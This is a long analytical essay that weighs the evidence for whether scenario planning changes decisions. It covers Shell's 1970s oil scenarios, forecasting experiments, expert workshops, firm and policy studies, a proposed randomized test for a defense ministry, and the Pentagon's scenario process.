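Pierre Wack, who ran Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, published two articles about it in *Harvard Business Review* after he retired. The first, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), covers the years up to the shock. It recounts that in 1965 Shell introduced a computerized system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and assumed that the future would be more of the same.

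Oil projects need a longer view, so Shell also asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead. They concluded that buyers would lose their advantage in the oil market, that spare production capacity would almost disappear, and that the Persian Gulf producers would limit their output. Forecasts based on past growth could not account for such a change. Shell tried scenarios alongside its old planning system in 1971 and phased that system out after recommending scenarios to the whole group in 1973.

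The 1971 set had four scenarios. The first assumed that existing trends would continue. In the second, producer governments tripled their take on each barrel when the Tehran price agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975. The third assumed weak economic growth, and the fourth assumed that coal and nuclear power would take market share from oil. Wack says the scenarios were each internally consistent and together covered a wide range of possible futures, but Shell's top managers could not see what to do with them. He concluded that the planners had given managers raw uncertainties and no way to judge them.

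His team then studied what each producing country wanted. By the oil companies' logic, Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn its government far more than it could usefully spend. Inflation would erode the banked surplus, so the Saudis would do better to leave some of the oil in the ground. No major exporter had both ample reserves and a great need for the money.

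In September 1972, Wack presented six scenarios to top management. In three of them, producers restricted supply and raised prices around 1975, and either private companies, governments or nobody solved the problem. The other three assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, which showed managers how much they had to believe for business to go on as usual. One became known as the "three miracles" scenario.

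The first miracle was in exploration. Shell's own staff gave each oil region a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves needed to meet demand in 1985. If the regions were independent, the chance that all three would succeed was 0.3³, or less than 3 percent. The second miracle was that producers would willingly deplete their reserves to suit their customers. The third was that no war in the region or other event would interrupt supply once there was no spare capacity to make up the loss.

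In response, managers extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and decided to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. But over the following months, Wack found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that writing a good document was not enough and that he had to change how managers saw the world.

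In the 1973 scenarios, Shell's planners compared the company to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. They told exploration managers to expect to lose most of their concessions soon, and refining and marketing managers to expect slow growth. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Wack writes of the managers that the events of October, when the war began, "soon made them believers."

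### Four claims in one story

The story combines four claims, and the evidence for each is different.

| Claim | Step on the ladder of effects | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Shell's planners foresaw the shock | None, since a correct forecast can go unused | Planning documents written before October 1973 |
| Managers' beliefs changed | First (beliefs) | Recollections of Wack and other Shell staff |
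| Shell changed its investments or refineries | Third (decisions) | General statements made years later |
| Shell earned more as a result | Fourth (outcomes) | Shell's claim of gains in the billions, without a calculation |

### What the planners foresaw

The best-supported claim is that Shell's planners expected a sharp rise in oil prices. Shell's book quotes a 1972 scenario text on such a rise, which "may take place at any moment in the next few years." The planners also understood that producers would have a reason to hold back oil that had nothing to do with hostility to the West.

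The scenarios placed the disruption at the Tehran renegotiation in 1975, but it came with a war two years earlier. They also seem to have underestimated its size. In the harshest 1971 scenario, the producers' take tripled by 1975, whereas the actual price of crude more than quadrupled in weeks, although take and price are not quite the same thing. An error of two years matters little to a company deciding whether to build refineries that would run for decades, but a company watching for signposts of a breakdown in the 1975 talks would have had no warning of the war.

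Jenny Andersson, a historian who studied the Shell planners' papers at Oxford, reports in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that BP also foresaw, in a 1967 study, that action by OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, would constrain supply. Angela Wilkinson, who spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team, and Roland Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario work. In *Living in the Futures* (2013), they write that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies did, despite what they call the mythology about the 1970s. Former Shell employees have little reason to play down the company's success, so this admission carries more weight than their praise would.

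It is also unclear how much of the foresight came from scenarios. By Wack's own account, the 15-year studies had identified the coming market shift before the 1971 set existed. *Oil scenarios for long-term business planning* (Jefferson and Voudouris, 2011) cites a January 1971 Shell planning paper whose title refers to a "probabilistic approach" to forecasting the producers' take up to 1985. Andersson dates the scenario work earlier, to a 1967 exercise with Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute that compared a world of continued growth, the "Belle Epoque," with a "world of internal contradictions" in which politics restricted the oil supply. On her dating, scenarios deserve more of the credit.

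By 1973, the planners had come to regard the disruption as certain. They threw out the three scenarios that assumed enough oil and described the phantom scenarios as illusions. This was in effect a good forecast with an uncertain date. It is weaker evidence for the usual advice to scenario writers, which is to take each future seriously and avoid choosing the most likely one.

### What managers believed

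The first set of scenarios changed few minds. Thomas Turnbull, a historian who used Wack's papers and British government records, writes in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022) that Wack's presentation of three scenarios to executives in June 1971 did little to stir them to action. Wack and his colleagues then went on a retreat to a monastery in France, where they planned to frustrate the senior executives for four or five days until they became receptive. Turnbull compares this technique to those of cults. If the technique worked, it would show that the planners were persuasive, but they could have used it to sell a bad scenario too.

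The September 1972 presentations went much better. The second tier of managers sat through unusually long meetings and seemed appreciative, so the planners thought they had won over a large share of them. That impression was misleading, because Wack later estimated that no more than a third of decision centers acted on the scenarios before the war. He doesn't explain how he counted the centers or what he accepted as acting on the scenarios. A third would be a substantial effect, but his figure is only an upper limit.

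Wack recalls that many executives were still reluctant to slow the building of refineries and tankers during the boom of 1972 and early 1973, and he wrote the phantom scenarios for them. The 1973 set was the one designed to change beliefs, and it had only a few months to do so before the embargo. The embargo then gave oil executives everywhere a reason to think differently about supply.

The accounts also disagree about dates. Wack says he presented the six scenarios in September 1972, and Turnbull says Shell circulated them internally late that year. Wilkinson and Kupers date the six to January 1973 and say that two more, on the likelihood of an energy shortage, followed nine months later, which would be around the time the war began. These differences of a few months matter for judging whether managers changed their minds before the shock or because of it.

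Better evidence may exist in the replies to a questionnaire Andersson mentions, in which planners asked all regional managers how the industry could regain its leading role. Any replies from before October 1973 would show what managers believed at the time. Without them, the case rests on statements such as that of Shell's head of scenarios, who told EarthSky that the scenarios helped the company understand the price problems in advance and "make good decisions."

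### The refinery decision

The decision to upgrade refineries is the most concrete business decision that people could credit to the scenarios. A simple refinery separates crude oil into heavy fuel oil, which power stations burn, and lighter products such as gasoline. Upgrading, also called conversion, adds equipment that breaks heavy fuel oil down into lighter products.

Suppose a simple refinery turns 100 barrels of crude into 40 of heavy fuel oil and 60 of lighter products. Oil prices jump, power stations switch to coal, and demand for fuel oil falls to 20 barrels, while drivers still want 60 barrels of gasoline and diesel. The simple refinery can still process 100 barrels, but it has to get rid of 20 barrels of fuel oil that nobody wants. An upgraded refinery can process 80 barrels, which yield 32 of fuel oil and 48 of lighter products, and convert 12 of the 32. It then has exactly the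 20 and 60 that customers want and has bought 20 fewer barrels of expensive crude. (The example ignores small losses in processing.)

The scenarios gave Shell a reason to upgrade. In the 1973 analysis, Wack's team argued that coal and nuclear power could replace oil in power stations, but that oil had no affordable substitute in transport. A refining manager who believed this would expect fuel oil to lose customers first. It is therefore plausible that the scenarios influenced the decision, but showing that they did would require a record of someone making this argument and someone approving the money.

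In his article, Wack names nobody who argued for upgrading and gives no date for a proposal. He does write that Shell companies had "generally—and successfully—aimed for a higher share of conversion" than their competitors, as an example of a common strategy that would no longer suit every country because the shock would affect each one differently. So if Shell had more conversion capacity than its rivals after 1973, part of the gap existed before the scenarios. A fair test would compare the growth in Shell's share of conversion after 1972 with the growth at other companies.

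Construction time also limits what the scenarios could have achieved. Wack writes that a new oil facility typically takes five years to bring into service, so a plant approved just after the September 1972 presentation would have opened in late 1977. Upgrading an existing refinery might be faster, but it probably couldn't have been finished in the 13 months before the shock. Shell would have gained a head start of about a year, or more if competitors reacted slowly to the shock. Canceling a planned refinery would have saved money sooner.

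Shell's anniversary book claims that the company gained billions of dollars because the 1973 scenarios led it to sell refineries and other plants or not replace them. The book does not list the refineries, date the sales, name the managers or explain how anyone calculated the gains. The sales might have resulted from the scenarios, or from the fall in demand that every oil company faced after 1973. Wilkinson and Kupers do not mention refineries, although they were looking for ways the scenarios had helped Shell. Shell's investment files could settle whether the scenarios led to the sales.

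One other change Wack names is that Shell gave its national companies more independence, which he says helped them adjust. He adds that Shell was already more decentralized than the other large oil companies, so the scenarios may have supported an existing policy.

### The warning to governments

Shell's decision to warn oil-importing governments is better documented than any change in refining. Turnbull describes a report known inside Shell as the "Pink Book," which Andersson's notes date to May 1973. In it, the planners expected world oil demand to double by 1985 and power to shift steadily toward the producers. They suggested that importing countries show they had alternatives to oil, and start by cutting waste. Turnbull thinks Shell wanted its customers to use less oil because this would weaken the threat of governments nationalizing its business. In October 1973, shortly before the embargo,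 Wack and his colleagues were visiting governments to make the case.

Shell might have warned governments even without the scenarios. Andersson reports that Shell's head told the British prime minister, Edward Heath, in 1971 that Middle Eastern reserves were declining, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies also issued warnings. The scenarios probably affected the content of Shell's warning more than whether Shell gave one. This is still an effect on a decision, though a smaller one than the usual story claims.

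The warning had little effect on governments before the shock. Wack says his team concluded from the meetings that governments would react only once it had happened. Turnbull argues the scenarios did shape British policy during the crisis, because former and seconded oil company employees brought the method and its ideas about saving energy into government. He also says Heath's government was itself enthusiastic about studying the future, which makes it hard to tell how much Shell added.

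Turnbull argues from Wack's papers that the scenarios influenced Shell, whereas the historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they affected its operations. Turnbull's clearest example is the decision to warn governments, for which he quotes a later note by Wack. Fosbrook could still be right about refineries and tankers, because that example does not concern them.

Andersson thinks most accounts misjudge the scenarios' purpose. In her reading, Shell used them to answer two groups that described oil as a limited resource. OPEC wanted the price to reflect that limit, and the Club of Rome's 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* argued that natural resources would limit economic growth. The scenarios described attractive futures, led by companies like Shell, in which such limits did not matter. If she is right, their main effect would be on public opinion and governments rather than on Shell's refinery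 budget.

Andersson's reading fits the scenarios of the 1980s better than those of 1972. Wack spent 1972 telling managers that the oil they were counting on would not arrive, so he was hardly describing a world without limits. Her archive also consists mainly of planners' papers, which are better evidence of what the planners wanted than of how other managers used their work.

### One company and its own witnesses

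Nobody knows what Shell would have done in 1973 without scenarios. Comparing Shell with BP or Exxon would help, but Shell already differed from them in its refineries and organization. A comparison within Shell might be more useful, because Shell introduced scenarios in stages. The central offices and certain large national companies used them in 1972, and the rest of the group in 1973. A historian with access to the budgets could check whether the companies that started in 1972 canceled more refinery projects before October 1973 than the others did. The large companies may have differed in other ways too, but this would still be far better evidence than memories.

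Most people who describe the scenarios' effects had worked on them or for Shell. Wack had a reputation to protect and, according to Andersson, helped found the Global Business Network in 1988, which sold scenario training to large companies. Michael Jefferson, another Shell veteran, makes a more modest case for scenarios. In the abstract of *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), he writes that nobody can foresee the future with certainty and that scenarios can help highlight opportunities and challenges. He has also endorsed *The Essence of Scenarios*, by Kupers and Wilkinson, as "an essential read." Several Shell veterans who agree may therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

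Shell's scenarios also attracted attention because they succeeded. Andersson writes that the Hudson Institute's corporate scenario project involved the world's largest multinationals. Suppose 20 companies took part, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of writing, by luck, a scenario that resembled the next big shock. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Business schools would then teach that company's story and ignore the others. Luck probably doesn't explain all of Shell's success, because its planners gave good reasons for their view and held it for several years. But a ministry can learn little about its own chances from one famous success, so studies of many organizations are more useful.

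### Lasting use as evidence

Defenders of the method can reply that Shell kept paying for it. The company had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates by 2013, although the practice nearly closed at least three times. Scenario work adds nothing directly to profits, so executives who knew far more about its results than any historian must have thought it worth keeping. This is a good argument, because a decision to keep spending money on a team is stronger evidence than praise for a workshop.

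But executives may have kept the team for other reasons. Wilkinson and Kupers found general agreement that the scenarios were valuable for dealing with people outside the company, because they helped Shell gain access to governments and state oil companies. On its website, Shell promotes the scenarios with a video in which the economics writer Tim Harford says that the process enriched his writing. A company can get these benefits without changing any of its investments.

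Wilkinson and Kupers report that Shell's team also kept writing scenarios in the 1980s, though top management largely ignored them. Wack warned Shell's managing directors about planning that resembles a rain dance, which has no effect on the weather even though some people enjoy it. Shell's anniversary book acknowledges that the memory of 1973 helped keep scenario planning alive, so its long use isn't independent evidence that the 1973 story is true.

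Shell's lasting use of scenarios is better evidence for the later ones than for the early ones. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that the later scenarios had "far deeper impact" because senior leaders were more involved, and that the practice took root only after training and a redesign of Shell's planning system. Wilkinson and Kupers conclude that scenarios about a particular project or country led to better decisions, but that global ones, like those of 1973, did so "only indirectly." Any surviving minutes from the three occasions when Shell nearly closed the scenario team would show which decisions its defenders could cite.

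## What experiments and program evaluations show

Researchers have seldom tested scenarios by giving them to some people and not to others, or even by recording what the same people thought beforehand. These comparisons are needed because no one can observe, for example, how Shell would have managed in 1973 without scenarios. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 distinct ways to create scenarios and add that researchers have tested few of them. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, reviewed 137 articles and found too few large studies to pool their results into one estimate through meta-analysis.

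### Confidence and bias

Overconfident people give ranges that are too narrow. To measure this, researchers ask subjects for their best estimate of a future number, such as a company's profit margin, and for a range they are 90 percent sure will contain it. The subjects then work through some scenarios and answer again.

In 1993, Paul Schoemaker published two experiments in which MBA students forecast ranges for numbers related to issues they had chosen themselves. The ranges widened after the students used scenarios. Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek reported the opposite effect. Psychology undergraduates who used scenarios to make forecasts five decades ahead, on subjects such as Chicago's murder rate, became more confident than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest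 two possible reasons for the conflict. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students probably knew their topics better. Without a control group, the ranges may have widened only because the students answered the same question twice.

Widening a planner's ranges improves them only if they were too narrow. If a planner gives 90 percent ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 of the true values should fall within them. Widening the ranges helps if they would otherwise contain only ten, but if they would already contain 18, it makes the forecasts vaguer and no better calibrated. Planners can't tell which case applies until the outcomes are known.

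Schoemaker argues that scenarios help by using one bias to counteract another. People overrate the likelihood of detailed stories, as the forecasters in Istanbul did, and this weakens their excessive faith in a single forecast. But the two errors may differ in size, so a vivid scenario could easily leave people overconfident in a different future.

The wording of the request also affects how wide a range people give. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* reports an experiment in which 264 people with university degrees saw diagrams of the forces that drive British house prices and COVID-19 deaths. They then gave high and low future values for both, after instructions that asked for "probable," "plausible" or "surprising" values. With the simpler house price diagram, the average gap between high and low was about £66,000 for "probable," £100,000 for "plausible"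 and £174,000 for "surprising." With the more complex diagram, the gaps were £85,000, £83,000 and £213,000. Asking for surprising outcomes is an easy way to widen a range. The participants were online volunteers who spent about 20 minutes on the task. All of them used scenario materials, so the experiment compares ways of running an exercise but doesn't test whether the exercise is worth running.

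Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. A minister with this bias might approve a convoy plan described as saving 80 of 100 ships but reject the same plan described as losing 20. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. They may have given high ratings because they enjoyed the exercise. The framing result is more convincing because liking the method can't by itself make a student less sensitive to wording.

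### Probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years collecting and scoring experts' political forecasts, found that scenarios can make forecasts worse. He writes that consultants urge clients "to imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would" (quoted in Econlib, 2006). He tried this on some of his experts and reported the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*.

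Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise held around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. Experts estimated the chance that Canada would break up, then the chances of more detailed futures that combined election results, the referendum, economic downturns and the level of acrimony. Their answers to the simple question added up to 100 percent, as probabilities must, but their answers for the detailed futures added up to 158 percent on average.

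In an invented example, planners first estimate the chance of any blockade of the island by the end of 2035. They then separately estimate the chance of each of six futures, defined so that exactly one will come true. Finally, they shrink all six estimates in proportion until they total 100%.

| Future | One question (%) | Six questions (%) | Shrunk to fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade that begins with customs inspections | | 15 | 10 |
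| Blockade that begins with a collision at sea | | 12 | 8 |
| Blockade that begins with a missile attack | | 9 | 6 |
| **Any blockade** | **5** | **36** | **24** |
| No blockade, and the dispute goes on as before | | 60 | 40 |
| No blockade, because of a treaty | | 30 | 20 |
| No blockade, because of a crisis in the neighbor's capital | | 24 | 16 |
| **No blockade** | **95** | **114** | **76** |
| **Total** | **100** | **150** | **100** |

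Each estimate looks cautious when the planners make it. They picture the collision, think of reasons why it might lead to a blockade, and settle on 12 percent without checking how much probability they have already assigned to the other five futures. By the end of the exercise, their estimate of the chance of a blockade has risen from 5 percent to 24 percent, although they have learned nothing new about the neighbor. In the earlier example, eight more escorts were worth buying if the chance of a blockade was above 8 percent, so the exercise alone would have made them seem worth buying.

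Shrinking the estimates so they add up to 100% doesn't bring back the original answer, because the result depends partly on how the planners divided the future into scenarios. If they had listed one kind of blockade and ten kinds of peace, the estimated chance of a blockade might have fallen. Someone who wants more escorts can therefore get a higher estimate for a blockade by adding blockade scenarios, even if every estimate is sincere.

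Tetlock's best forecasters suffered most. He called them foxes because they drew on many ideas, unlike hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes' probability estimates for the detailed futures added up to 209 percent. Foxes readily see the case for outcomes they don't expect, which usually helps them, but here they could find a good reason for nearly every future on the list. After they adjusted their estimates to add up to 100 percent, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level, and the hedgehogs had not become more open-minded.

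This is a serious warning for anyone who assigns probabilities to scenarios, though training may prevent the damage. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a later forecasting tournament in which organizers taught some participants to develop scenarios and others to reason with probabilities. The training took less than an hour a year over four years. The scenario lessons covered drivers, best and worst cases, and the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. Collins calls the tournament's training a rare exception, because attempts to train people out of their biases generally fail. A defense ministry could apply the 100 percent rule at no cost by asking planners for the simple estimate first and showing them the running total.

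### Choices made by working experts

Phadnis and colleagues ran the most realistic studies of whether scenarios change choices. They held workshops at three American transportation agencies: a state department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The agencies invited participants for their knowledge, including company owners, freight executives and government planners, and told them that their views would inform real plans. The participants judged investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over the next 30 years.

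A few days before the workshop, each expert filled in a private questionnaire about what the agency should do with each investment. The researchers then assigned each expert one scenario at random, keeping the mix of shippers, carriers and officials roughly equal across groups. At the workshop, experts with the same scenario discussed it together, divided 100 points among the investments, and vetoed between one and three that they judged wasteful in that future. They then filled in the questionnaire again. In the afternoon, they watched videos of all the scenarios, heard the other groups explain their votes, and answered a third time.

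Reading one scenario shifted the experts' judgments in its favor. At the port, 288 of 404 judgments (71 percent) changed between the first questionnaire and the second. Among the changed judgments, 39 of 62 about investments the group had voted useful in its scenario became more favorable, and 48 of 70 about investments it had voted wasteful became less favorable. Part of this pattern may come from the method, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, and someone who has just bet chips on a rail line may feel obliged to support it. Still, a ministry that circulates a single scenario should expect its readers to shift toward options that suit that scenario.

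Seeing all the scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. At the port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, on a scale where 1 means certainty. Although 198 of 285 judgments changed, the increases and decreases cancelled out.

Experts were least likely to change the judgments they were most confident in. In both the state and port studies, about 36 percent of the highest-confidence judgments changed after one scenario, compared with almost 70 percent of the less confident judgments in the state study. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since someone who is already certain can't become more certain. But if the rest is real, a single workshop will have the least effect on senior officers with the firmest views, who may be the people planners most want to reach.

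The federal agency's workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings, 27 experts chose one of four ways to invest. Option 1 committed the agency to specific projects, option 4 only set money aside for that type of infrastructure, and the other two lay in between.

| Option | Choices before | Choices after all scenarios |
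|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
| 2 | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3 | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4 (most flexible) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

This shift is real but modest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, which appears to summarize the same research, says that choices "often changed dramatically," but half the choices at the federal agency were still for the least flexible option. One possible reason, according to Phadnis and colleagues, is that American infrastructure was in such poor condition that the experts may have wanted specific repairs whatever the future held.

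The studies had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. A day of talking with other experts could have produced the shift even without scenarios. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible options, and after a day of hearing about uncertainty, participants could have guessed which answer their hosts would like. The 351 pairs of choices came from only 27 people, so the statistics may make the shift look more certain than it is. Above all, nobody would hold the experts accountable for their recommendations, and the researchers did not report what the agencies later built. The studies provide strong evidence that a scenario workshop can change advice, but little evidence about whether it affects decisions.

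### Scenarios compared with forecasts

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) included the comparison that the transportation studies lacked. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery to serve several goals under great uncertainty. All used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many strategies, but one version was built around scenarios and the other around forecasts.

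Columbia Climate School's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, describes the idea behind the experiment, that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. People with and without scenarios explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios were more likely to choose a robust strategy. Gong and colleagues think this was mainly because scenario users paid more attention to the worst cases. Scenarios may not have changed how people explored because the tool already pushed both groups to explore.

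Whether the robust choice was better depends on how good the forecasts were. Defense planners seldom have reliable forecasts, so the fishery result is encouraging for them, but the hypothetical fishery did not include military leaders defending their budgets.

Some management scholars reject laboratory studies for that reason. Henry Mintzberg, a well-known critic of formal planning, argued in 1977 that artificially simple experiments remove the complexity that determines how an organization responds. Derbyshire and colleagues quote him and reply that researchers can repeat a test in different forms and settings instead of relying on one perfect experiment. The fishery and transportation studies, for example, have different weaknesses. One had a comparison group but an imaginary problem, and the other had real experts but no comparison group. In both, people who used scenarios moved toward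 plans that would hold up in more than one future.

### Firms that use scenarios

Studies of whole organizations try to measure whether using scenarios improves outcomes. The best known is by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001). According to the European Environment Agency, it covered two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, and found that firms using scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. The agency's review found no other study that concretely measured the effect of scenarios on an organization's performance.

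Phadnis and colleagues object that stronger firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. Suppose an industry has 100 firms, and scenarios have no effect on profits. Fifty firms are well run and earn a 12 percent return, and 30 of them use scenarios because they can afford a planning department. The other 50 earn 6 percent, and ten of them use scenarios. The 40 users earn an average of (30 × 12 + 10 × 6) / 40 = 10.5 percent, and the 60 non-users earn (20 × 12 + 40 × 6) / 60 = 8 percent. A survey would accurately show that scenario users earn 2.5 points more, even though scenarios did not cause the difference.

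Researchers can improve on this by measuring scenario use first and profits several years later. The later profits then can't have paid for the scenarios, but good management may still explain both the scenario use and the higher profits. Firms that go bankrupt between the two measurements also drop out of the data unless researchers track them down. Comparing firms of similar size and past profit would help, since the European Environment Agency notes that most scenario users are large firms in capital-intensive industries that plan more than ten years ahead. A ministry couldn't apply these methods directly because it has no profits to compare.

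*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) introduces a journal issue containing two case studies of what organizations did with their scenarios. In one, Wade and colleagues examined the public reports of 24 large Australian companies on how climate change might affect them. Many treated scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise, and only some showed concrete changes in their investments, business models or risk management. Public reports are imperfect evidence, since a company may keep a real change of plan confidential or exaggerate a trivial one. Still, the study suggests that requiring scenarios is more likely to produce documents than to change decisions.

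The other case is NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs American human spaceflight. In 2005, a new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the center acted as an "integrator" linking NASA with companies and foreign partners. The center's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, partly because many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and wrote their own based on traditional assumptions. Yet the integrator idea kept coming up. The center later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist.

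In their study, González and Heracleous credit the scenarios with starting this change. The lead researcher had spent more than three decades at NASA, which gave the study unusual access but also made it partly a memoir. An obvious rival explanation is that commercial spaceflight grew enormously in the following years, so the center would have needed partners even without the scenarios. Dated minutes that mention the integrator idea before the companies had succeeded would considerably strengthen the case that the scenarios started the change.

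None of the four articles in the issue reports a trial of scenarios written by language models. The editors say several submissions about AI did not pass review. A fair trial would give planners unlabeled sets of human-written and machine-written scenarios, and record both their decisions and which set they preferred.

### Scenarios in public policy

For the European Environment Agency, Robert Lempert and three colleagues reviewed 52 studies of how scenarios work in practice and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims often made about their benefits. Lempert helped invent scenario discovery and has spent much of his career promoting this kind of analysis, so he had reason to report a more favorable result. The few studies that did evaluate scenarios generally found them useful, but mostly for learning.

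In one study, managers and stakeholders of a California water agency attended climate change workshops that used scenario-based tools. They came to understand the problem better, and their views on how to respond shifted. In a second study, people who took part in a scenario project rated their own communication skills more highly afterward. The California result is more useful to an agency, because the second study measured only how participants saw themselves. There was less evidence of effects beyond the participants. A comparison of four sets of scenarios on global environmental change found that people mostly used them as inputs to more modeling, though the scenarios sometimes helped to frame public debate.

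A Dutch case shows why the effects of scenarios on decisions are hard to trace. Researchers watched a planning institute build scenarios using the usual grid, in which each of two axes represents an uncertain driver. They found that participants held three contradictory views of what the axes meant. The project went ahead anyway and produced several publications that treated the axes differently. If an official had cited these scenarios to support a decision, another member of the same team could have disagreed about what they implied.

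Public agencies also face obstacles that a company like Shell does not. A government scenario team may answer to several departments with different goals, while a company's team usually has a clear client. Departments also tend to work separately, which makes it hard to plan for developments that affect several of them. The European Environment Agency warns that better long-term analysis won't change the priorities of ministers who care mainly about the next election. It recommends having policymakers help write the scenarios, because this makes the results more credible to them. This is good advice, but it makes evaluation harder, since people who helped write a scenario have a stake in saying that it worked.

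### A test a ministry could run

A defense ministry approves a fleet plan perhaps once a decade, too rarely for an experiment. But it could test scenarios on the dozens of smaller proposals it approves every year for stockpiles, radar sites, charter contracts and spare parts.

Suppose the ministry collects 80 proposals. Each sponsor first files a draft decision that says what to buy, how much, when, and on what terms the ministry could cancel. An official then draws 40 of the proposals by lot. For each of these, the people responsible spend half a day testing the draft against a scenario set. Each of the other 40 gets a review of the same length, with the same number of people, but without scenarios. The transportation studies lacked this second group, which shows how often an ordinary meeting would have changed the plan.

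The ministry can then compare each approved decision with its draft. Two people who don't know which session each proposal went through should record any change in quantity, timing or cancellation terms, and check a year later whether the change survived the budget. Wright and colleagues argue that a good scenario exercise should end with specific actions, named people responsible for them, an end date and a record of the reasoning. Such a record would show why a plan changed, or whether the scenarios left it unchanged but gave officials a better reason for it, an effect that Phadnis and colleagues suggest looking for.

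Eighty proposals are enough to detect only a large effect. If ordinary reviews changed 30 percent of drafts and scenario sessions changed 60 percent, a test of this size would have about an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If scenarios raised the share only from 30 to 45 percent, the ministry would need about 160 proposals in each group for the same chance. It could get them by running the test for several years or by pooling results with allies. If a smaller test found no significant difference, that would not prove that scenarios are useless.

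The groups could also influence each other. An officer who attends a scenario session may raise the same futures in a later ordinary review, which would make scenarios look less effective than they are. The ministry could reduce this by assigning whole directorates to one method or the other, but it would then have perhaps ten units to compare instead of 80.

A changed decision may be worse than the original. To check, the ministry could give outside experts the draft and approved versions of each proposal, without saying which is which, and ask how both would perform in a list of futures. The list should include some not used in the sessions. Otherwise the experts would reward plans for doing well in futures their authors had already seen.

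A defense ministry could not randomize its next fleet plan, but it could ask its admirals to file a signed draft before they see the scenarios. A historian could later compare that draft with the ships the navy ordered, a comparison no one can make for Shell's refinery decisions.

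## Scenarios in Pentagon strategy reviews

The US Defense Department ran a formal process for writing shared planning scenarios, Support for Strategic Analysis (SSA), from 2002 until about 2018. Because the department created SSA to inform decisions about strategy and spending, its record is a good test of whether scenarios change an institution's decisions. The evidence also depends less on friendly insiders than the evidence on Shell does, since those who have examined SSA include government auditors and a participant who thought it had largely failed to shape strategy. The scenarios are classified, so outsiders can judge their effects better than their quality.

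### From two wars to a shared library

After the Cold War, the Pentagon no longer had a Soviet army to measure its forces against. Its 1993 Bottom-Up Review adopted the ability to fight two wars as the standard, and planners relied on the same two scenarios, wars with Iraq and North Korea, for the rest of the decade. According to Fitzsimmons, they also varied the details within each war too little.

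Each service also wrote its own scenarios. Officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that each service's analysis tended to favor the forces it already preferred (*Defense Strategy*, 2019). Meetings about priorities turned into arguments over assumptions, and the defense secretary had no neutral way to compare a Navy request for ships with an Air Force request for fighters. Donald Rumsfeld, who became secretary in 2001, found this frustrating.

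In December 2002, the Pentagon ordered a common process for developing scenarios and data, so that every service would start from the same ones. Its founders also wanted the scenarios to cover more kinds of conflict than one pair of wars, and they wanted senior leaders, who had hardly known about the old scenarios, to choose and approve the new ones. If a Navy study and an Air Force study disagreed, leaders could then rule out different starting assumptions about the enemy's missiles as the cause. The founders did not intend to dictate which assumptions were right.

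### From scenario to budget

Three offices led SSA: the policy office under the defense secretary, the Joint Staff (which supports the country's top military officers), and the secretary's main analysis office, now called Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). The last column below uses invented details from the island example.

| Step | Who does it | What it contains | Island example |
|---|---|---|---|
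| Planning scenario | Policy office | The threat, the goals and the main assumptions | The neighbor inspects ships, and the aim is to keep the port supplied |
| Concept of operations | Joint Staff | How the military would respond, and with which major units | Twelve escorts lead convoys from two bases |
| Detailed data set | CAPE | Refined numbers and types of every unit needed | Supply ships, helicopters, crews and missiles |
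| Service analysis | Each service | The service's own estimate of the forces it needs | The navy tests its planned fleet |
| Budget request | Each service | What the service asks to buy | Money for escorts |

The Pentagon told the services to treat the forces named in these documents as a starting point for further analysis that could show leaders the risks of different forces and ways of fighting. It did not intend the named forces as requirements.

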